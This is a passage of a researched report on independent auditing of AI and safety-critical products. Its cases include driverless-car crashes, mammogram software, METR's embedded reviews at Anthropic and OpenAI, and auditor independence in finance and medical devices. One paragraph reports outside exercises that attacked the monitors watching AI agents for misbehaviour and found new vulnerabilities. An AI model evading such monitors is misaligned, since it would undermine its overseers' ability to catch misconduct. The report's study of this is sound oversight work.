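The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver's inattention. But it also found that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly, and had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for not overseeing the tests enough.

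An outside audit would very probably have found these faults. They were decisions that Uber had made and recorded, so an auditor would not have had to wait for a rare event to reveal them. An auditor could have discovered most of them by asking what happened if a person crossed away from a crosswalk, or by watching the drivers at work for a few days. Arizona did not require anyone to make such checks. The NTSB recommended that companies submit a safety assessment to NHTSA before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate it.

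### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

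More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators the next day. At the meetings, Cruise staff tried to play a video of the crash, but poor internet connections interrupted it, and the staff did not mention the dragging. The DMV says it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned about the rest from another government agency. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

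The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. A law firm that Cruise had hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

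An auditor might have found the technical fault by asking how the car checks for a person underneath before it moves after a collision. That is a natural question for a safety case, though it is easier to think of now than in 2022. An audit completed before the crash could not, however, have examined the incomplete account of it. Reporting duties eventually exposed that account, but only because one agency had seen more than another and the two compared what they had seen. If every regulator had received the same shortened version, the public might have waited much longer to learn the truth. NHTSA would have been in a stronger position with a right to collect the full video and vehicle data itself.

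### Tesla's systems and statistics

Tesla's crash statistics for Full Self-Driving illustrate another problem with evidence from a company. Tesla compares cars using the system with other cars. Because a human supervises the system, its crash rate reflects the software and the driver together, so it can't show how the software would do alone. In June 2026, two senators asked NHTSA to examine the figures, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026).

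NHTSA has several investigations open into Tesla. One began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another began in October 2025 after dozens of reports of cars running red lights or driving in the wrong lane. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection.

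NHTSA learned of the driving faults from complaints and crash reports, not from an audit. Audits are good at finding faults like late reporting. An auditor with access to Tesla's records could compare the date the company learned of each crash with the date it told NHTSA.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Georgia drove around one. The agency's form lists "Media Reports" as the prompt (NHTSA, 2025). Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to ask whether Waymo would stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses, as the district had requested. Waymo declined, saying its recent software fixes were sufficient, according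 to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo agreed to a recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it explains that some cars stopped for a bus, or began to, and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. A test that recorded only whether the car stopped would have missed this. The report also mentions features designed to keep Waymos from holding up priority vehicles, so two sensible aims may have conflicted.

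The software update reached 3,067 cars. Another incident occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, and the NTSB is investigating it along with similar ones. In November NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymos to determine whether a recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may mean violations have become rarer, but a count of citations leaves out those that nobody noticed.

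Federal crash reports were of little use here because they don't include cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone. The people who counted the violations worked for the school district and had their own records, much like the Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model. TÜV SÜD finished its audit of Waymo's safety case process, and approved the process, around the time the cars were passing buses. It was checking how Waymo manages its claims, so its audit could miss the problem. An audit of the cars would have needed to include long waits behind buses to find the fault.

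The reporting system worked better when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child, who had run out from behind a double-parked car, had minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation. The important judgement here is how slowly a car should pass a school during drop-off. An auditor could raise that question in advance, but would need a standard for what speed is slow enough.

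### Cars in closed lanes

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 included one for cars that slowed down and then drove into standing water on faster roads, and another for cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways and kept driving at speed. In both cases, NHTSA records show that Waymo restricted where or when its cars drove while it worked on a permanent repair.

The construction fault recurred in November, when three Waymos entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past police officers who were slowing traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. The DMV now barred Waymo from California's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo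 pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the construction zone. The company also stopped using freeways in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 vehicles at the end of the month.

California's permit system was useful here because the DMV could ban Waymo's taxis from freeways by changing one permit condition, while still allowing them on ordinary streets. The change took effect on 11 November. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in a year that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway trips in the state.

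An outside audit before Waymo started driverless freeway trips could reasonably have caught this fault, because construction zones are common enough to be on any list of freeway hazards. A narrower audit after May would have been even more useful. The fault was known by then, and an independent tester could have driven the updated cars through a variety of lane closures before the DMV let them back on the freeway. NHTSA's recall query on school buses is a check of this kind, but it began about a year after Waymo said the update was complete.

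## What must an auditor see and do?

TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo did not reveal the school bus problem, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the auditors looked for it. An audit's findings depend on what the auditor asks, tests and has access to. An invented audit of mammogram software illustrates most of the steps.

### Fixing the claim and the intended use

The auditor first needs a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. "Our software finds 85% of breast cancers" leaves out the patients, the machines, the threshold, the follow-up period and the false alarms. A better version would be "For women aged 50 to 70 at routine screening, on this model of machine, version 3 of the software at a threshold of 0.4 flags at least 85% of the cancers diagnosed within two years, and at most 7% of healthy women."

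The intended use determines whether those figures are good enough. A sensitivity of 85% may be fine if a radiologist also reads every image, but not if the software alone decides which women to send home. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that developers should also consider foreseeable misuse, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. For example, a clinic short of radiologists might start using software meant as a second reader as its only reader. The auditor should write down such cases at the start, along with the pass mark and the method of analysis, so that the results can't influence these choices.

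### Testing on data the developer has never seen

Next, the auditor needs images that the developer has never had, ideally from a screening programme that supplied none of the training data. The auditor should check this by searching the training data for the same patients. It should withhold the diagnoses until the software has scored every image. The Grampian researchers did this with Mia and needed only the scores, not a copy of the model.

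An auditor should run two tests. The first repeats the developer's own test, using the version on sale and the threshold customers use. The second uses the new images. Suppose the developer reports a sensitivity of 88%. If the repeat gives 80%, the original figure probably came from another version, another threshold or a mistake in the analysis. If the repeat gives 88% but the new images give 80%, the more likely causes are data leakage, tuning on the test set, or different patients and machines. An auditor who ran only the second test would get 80% in both cases and could not tell the developer what to fix.

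### How many cases are enough?

The number of cancers needed to measure a sensitivity of *p* to within a margin of *d*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

To estimate a mammogram-reading system's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, when the sensitivity is near 85%, an auditor needs about 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15/0.05² ≈ 196 cancers. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the auditor needs the records of about 196/0.006 ≈ 32,700 women. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would take more than three years to collect them, plus the follow-up period, but a national archive of old mammograms may already hold enough.

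The auditor needs to run the software on images from only about 2,700 of the 32,700 women, as long as someone has searched the full set of records for the cancers. Sensitivity depends only on the women with cancer, and specificity only on the others. By the same formula, a random sample of about 2,500 women without cancer would measure a specificity near 93% to within one point.

With a margin of 5 points, if the software flags 85% of the 196 cancers, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, so the result would neither confirm nor refute the claim of "at least 85%". The software would have to flag about 90% to confirm it. Halving the margin would require four times as many cancers, and therefore a sample of about 130,700 women.

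The margin of error is wider for subgroups. If one woman in ten has breast implants, the 32,700 records would include only about 20 cancers in women with implants, and the margin would be about 16 points. The auditor therefore has to decide early which groups matter most and collect extra cases from them. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With twenty groups and the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look worse by luck alone, if the tests are independent. If a group does badly, the auditor needs to test it again on new images before drawing conclusions.

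For rare failures, the auditor can calculate what a run of successes would show. To be 95% confident that a driverless car disobeys fewer than one police signal in 100, the auditor would need 299 tests without a failure. Waiting for that many encounters with police officers on the road would take too long, so these tests have to take place on a track or in a simulator.

### Reading the records

An auditor can't tell from test results how the developer built its product. Kim and colleagues tell auditors to collect the data, the models, the documentation and the source code, including the code used to analyse the results. An auditor can use these to find out how many versions the team tried on the test set, which analyses it dropped, and whether anyone objected to the choice of labels. Auditors can learn from incident logs what has gone wrong since launch and how quickly the company reported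 it.

A genuine record can still mislead if it is incomplete. A log of a car's collisions, for instance, may be accurate but contain no near misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and made a digital fingerprint of each, so that anyone could detect later changes. For 74 addresses, the recording stopped at exactly the software's size limit. Those fingerprints were correct but may have covered only part of the content. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why.

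### Interviewing staff, and a trial of the method

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. In the assurance framework that Kim and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the assessor interviews leaders, designers, developers, the staff who deploy the system, its users and the people it affects. The questions range from whether AI was a sensible solution to the problem through to how the organisation monitors the system in use.

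The assessor then scores each topic on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate scores for how the team worked and what resulted. A team that never considered how people do the task today would be lagging, for example. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
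3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The first grade is a useful option, because an auditor without it may feel obliged to give an opinion on thin evidence.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One labelled business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They also asked six experts what they thought of the framework.

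The interviews did turn up problems. One person said the document tool came about because managers were eager to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Another described "building something that no one was asking for". A prospective user of the housing system wanted to know how it would affect people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, and the turnover had left gaps in what people knew. Kim and colleagues conclude that the best time for an assessment is early, while people still remember their decisions and can easily change them.

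The trial tested only half of the method, because the researchers did not collect data, performance figures or documents for either system. They therefore could not compare what people told them with what the systems did. By the framework's own standards, an assessor who cannot make that comparison should arguably give the first grade. The researchers also didn't interview anyone who needed housing. Kim and colleagues call the evidence exploratory, and it can't show that an assessment makes systems safer or that two assessors would reach the same grade. One expert, a lawyer at a large carmaker, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

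### Corrections, publication and expiry

The auditor shows the developer a draft before publication, since outsiders easily misunderstand an unfamiliar system. Brundage and colleagues want a structured process in which the developer can correct factual errors but can't influence the conclusions. A simple safeguard would be to publish each change the developer requested, along with the auditor's response.

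The published report should give the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. If some details are confidential, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor publish a redacted version, while the company's board, executives and sometimes a regulator receive the full report.

The audit report should also state which changes would void its findings. For mammogram software, these would include a new version, a new threshold and an upgrade to the X-ray machine. Some of these changes happen without the developer's knowledge, so the auditor could add a condition that anyone can check. For example, the findings could lapse if the share of women flagged in any month falls outside a stated range, which would have caught the machine upgrades in Grampian.

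Auditing is harder when a product changes all the time. If every software update cancelled a driverless car's audit, the car would rarely have a valid one, but if no update did, the audit would soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the type of check to the speed of change. Auditors would periodically examine what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated tests to monitor whatever changes daily.

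### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run new cases through the system and count the errors | Why the errors happen, and how the developer built and tested the system |
| Model internals | See what an output depends on, and search for inputs that cause failures | Why the developer chose its data and labels, and what has gone wrong in use |
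| Documents and staff | Trace decisions, dropped analyses and past incidents | How the system handles cases that nobody has recorded |

An auditor with its own images and diagnoses can test a claim about sensitivity using only query access. The researchers in Scotland and Switzerland found threshold problems without seeing inside the software. But an auditor who sends queries to a company's server has to trust that it runs the same version customers use.

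In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that queries alone are insufficient for a rigorous audit. With query access to the skin lesion model that relied on surgical ink, an auditor could find out which parts of a photograph affect its score by altering one pixel at a time, but a million-pixel image would take a million queries. With the weights, the auditor can calculate the effect of every pixel in one backward pass through the model, the operation developers use in training. The auditor can then use these results to search for small changes that make the model fail. For language models, access to the weights also allows further training, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal.

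To find the main fault in Epic's sepsis model, an auditor needed to know that Epic had defined sepsis partly by billing codes. Full access to the weights would not have revealed this, but the documents or the staff could have in an afternoon. Documents are not sufficient either, because they record what people believed about the system, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Auditors also need enough time with a system and the freedom to decide how to test it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 standard under which auditors should at least be able to make open-ended queries, and preferably examine model internals. They should also have enough computing power and time, and control over the methods and the presentation of results. Across the twelve evaluations of AI in Africa that the paper covers, evaluators who designed their own tests but depended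 on others for computing power or model access were at most partly independent. In one international exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and impersonation, but there is no record of it running the models itself.

### Grading the audit

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the audit could have found. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. At level 1, which they considered the best existing practice as of January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's claims and examines the company as a whole. They recommend level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as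 a near-term goal for the leading companies.

At level 4, the auditor could be sure the company had not deceived it about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use three scales, which rate the auditor's independence separately from the quality of the evidence. On a single scale, a strength in one can hide a weakness in the other. The table shows their scales for control of the auditor and for evidence.

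| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence is proof against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer, reviewing its own work | Nothing, since it is the AI system's own account |
| 1 | The developer, through a second team in the same reporting line | Alteration by the AI system, but not by the company running it |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer pays | Alteration after someone has made the record |
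| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Fabrication before the record exists |

A company could reach grade 2 for evidence by sending a fingerprint of each record to an outside witness as soon as it makes the record. Grade 3 needs special hardware that certifies which program produced the record. The lowest grade counts for the whole audit, so an audit would get a 1 if the company could have edited the logs, even if the auditor had complete access to them and no matter how independent the auditor was.

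This strict rule treats an audit with one weakness the same as an audit with three, so readers have to check the separate grades to see the difference. The scheme is also for AI agents, which act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional audit is enough for a model that scores cases for a human to decide, which would cover most mammogram software. They also warn that an audit can get a high grade and still be "well-attested irrelevance" if the auditor asks the wrong questions.

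### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators now have their deepest access at AI companies. Six METR employees have employee-like access to Anthropic and work with company equipment in a workspace that Anthropic provides, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

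METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster than expected has less time to prepare safeguards. The study occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also supplied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as its forecasts for a future model.

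METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. One central piece of evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 for the index. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

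Readers can't fully check an audit's conclusions when the developer redacts key evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that they could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They had the right to disclose the redactions, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. That is much better than silent redaction, since readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

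METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and questioned how the public version described AI's acceleration of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

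The numerical difference is tiny, and METR did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. However, Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but it thinks the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's staff had done the analysis and recorded their doubts, but only someone who had read both the private and public versions could point out that the public one left readers with a firmer impression.

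Evaluators with access have also found more practical faults. METR lists two exercises in 2026, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI, in which one or two outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents for misbehaviour. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities both times. This supports the premise that outsiders can find faults that careful developers miss, though it doesn't show what share of the remaining faults they found.

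OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz considers this less than OpenAI had promised, but he welcomes the choice of assessors.

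The terms vary even between reviews of the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it. It did neither, and they made only minor changes after its feedback. Although Anthropic removed a great deal when it had less power to do so, it removed nothing here, most likely because a review based on one report contained few secrets. A company will want to keep more of an auditor's evidence private when the auditor looks deeper.

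### Secrecy and security

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information secret because it could help people misuse its models, and details of its training and computing power because they are commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one if faster competitors would leave everyone less time to prepare.

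Giving auditors confidential files also creates a security risk, because each auditor becomes another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credit with AI providers, though the key worked only for public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. That attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

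Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to test their defences. The most sensitive material can stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team read it under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI model could also analyse files that the company won't show to any outsider and give the auditor only the results, though the auditor would need a reason to trust that model.

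Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements nobody else can examine. She also doubts that AI companies are ready for audits in the strict sense, because they rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove true or false. On this view, METR's work at Anthropic is closer to an expert investigation than an audit against a standard.

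Others doubt that an evaluator can do much from inside a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only such authority as Anthropic could withdraw. Since Gyges wrote this in September, METR has published a finding unfavorable to Anthropic. But the point about authority still stands, because METR has access only for as long as Anthropic allows it.

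Secrecy is a weaker excuse for companies that sell mammogram software or driverless cars. An auditor can publish the number of cancers a product missed on each type of machine, or the number of closed lanes a car drove into, without revealing how the software works. A competitor would learn very little from those figures, but a hospital or a city could use them to decide whether to allow the product.

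## Can an auditor paid by the developer be objective?

A hospital that relies on an auditor's figures needs to know whether the auditor had a reason to favor the product. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next time. Waymo commissioned its own audits from TÜV SÜD, and makers of mammogram software usually choose and pay their notified body.

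An auditor paid by the developer has several reasons to be lenient. In their 2006 paper on auditor independence, Moore and colleagues cite evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They also describe auditors who bid low for an audit in the hope of selling the client other services later. A large audit firm may be able to withstand losing any one client, but the career of the partner in charge can depend on keeping that client.

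An AI company can influence auditors through access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to see its next model, so they may feel pressure to soften a finding even if a charity pays their salaries.

### Deliberate shading and moral seduction

Moore and colleagues think auditors more often drift towards a client's view, gradually and without noticing, than lie, for example by recording a legal figure after measuring illegal pollution. They call this drift "moral seduction".

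They suggest how this might happen over four years. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor lets it pass, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear breach, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both covering up what they did in earlier years. This is a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and nobody has observed the whole sequence in an experiment.

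Moore and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. Financial auditors are asked to approve someone else's proposal, because the client prepares the accounts. An auditor who comments on a developer's safety case is in the same position, whereas one who runs their own tests has to produce their own figure.

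Penalties deter deliberate lying only if they are large enough. Suppose a false report gains an auditor *G* in saved work and future business, a checker catches it with probability *q*, and getting caught costs *L*. A calculating auditor will be honest only if

*qL* > *G*.

The penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain to deter an auditor from lying if checkers catch one false report in 100, and more than five times the gain if they catch one in five. But an auditor who sincerely believes a slanted report won't weigh the penalty against the gain, and investigators may find no incriminating email.

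### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

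The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, with four changes:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
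4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the usual system. The table combines all the pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New system |
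|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The false readings tended to be just within the legal limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported airborne dust at between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants. In the repeat readings, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

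Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. A few very dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

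The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take a bribe on top of the higher fee if nobody repeated their readings, and they could still win business by being known as lenient if they weren't assigned at random.

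They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. A second laboratory can repeat a pollution reading, and mammogram software could just as easily be rerun on a random fifth of an auditor's images, but a judgement about whether a safety case is convincing can't be checked in the same way. The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten in the year before the study. Plants would have had much less reason to clean up if accurate reports had had no consequences.

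### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Moore and colleagues put the correction at $650 million. Andersen had a Professional Standards Group whose job was to resist pressure from clients, but the firm's most senior managers overruled the group's recommendations about the Enron account.

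A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, after its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but the firm had already collapsed.

Andersen had earned slightly more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other work than for the audit, and many people blamed the scandal on this. The arrangement was common, and by 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing. But Moore and colleagues acknowledge that studies disagree about whether high consulting fees bias audits. Evidence of deliberate wrongdoing is stronger in another Andersen case, that of the rubbish collection company Waste Management. The company overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and US regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide accurate figures from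 the public.

### The certifier of PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants worldwide. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company separate from the TÜV SÜD that audited Waymo. PIP was approved to use one medical silicone gel but secretly filled many implants with its own unapproved gel. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. According to AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018), PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence, and TÜV Rheinland maintained that the fraud was undetectable.

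The courts disagreed, partly because of PIP's gel purchases. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, according to justice.fr (2021). PIP had been hiding its own gel during the annual audits, and the court said the discrepancy should have led to surprise visits, which would have exposed the scheme.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that PIP recorded no purchases of approved gel in 2004 and that auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary had access to its accounts. The auditors had also found serious, recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but they played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to the company. This looks a lot like moral seduction, although the court was ruling on negligence and did not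 try to establish what the auditors privately believed.

The courts took more than ten years to decide who was liable. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision, and the Cour de cassation quashed that reversal in 2018. Jones Day (2019) explains that TÜV's subsidiary had said it checked PIP's raw material records, so it should have investigated what they showed.

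In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties, which Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* called a further step towards compensating tens of thousands of women. But the court also quashed parts of the earlier judgments and sent the case to an appeal court in Lyon. One error was the Paris court's ruling that TÜV had no duty to make surprise visits before September 2006, even though that court had itself found that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that in two further rulings in 2024 the Cour de cassation again held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make such visits.

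TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the company's side. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. French criminal courts also found that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of PIP's fraud. Both points are correct, but a victim of fraud can still be negligent in failing to notice it.

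### How often are financial audits deficient?

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The figures come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

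| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found faults in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. The rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms, at 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

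These figures show that auditors often express more confidence than their work supports, but not that a third of company accounts are wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the audit industry's Center for Audit Quality, states that accounts can be accurate even if the audit was deficient. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. The figures don't measure bias, since an auditor may gather too little evidence because of haste or poor training.

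The fall to 8% means either that audits have improved a great deal or that the inspectors have become lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the improvement is implausibly fast. Ernst & Young's rate, for instance, fell from 28% to 5% in one year. The post notes that the government had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and that the PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but nothing similar this time.

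The four firms' total fell from about 50 deficient audits out of 255 to 20 out of 256, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The inspection process is confidential, and the suspicions in the blog post are speculative by its own account.

### Evidence that paid audits help

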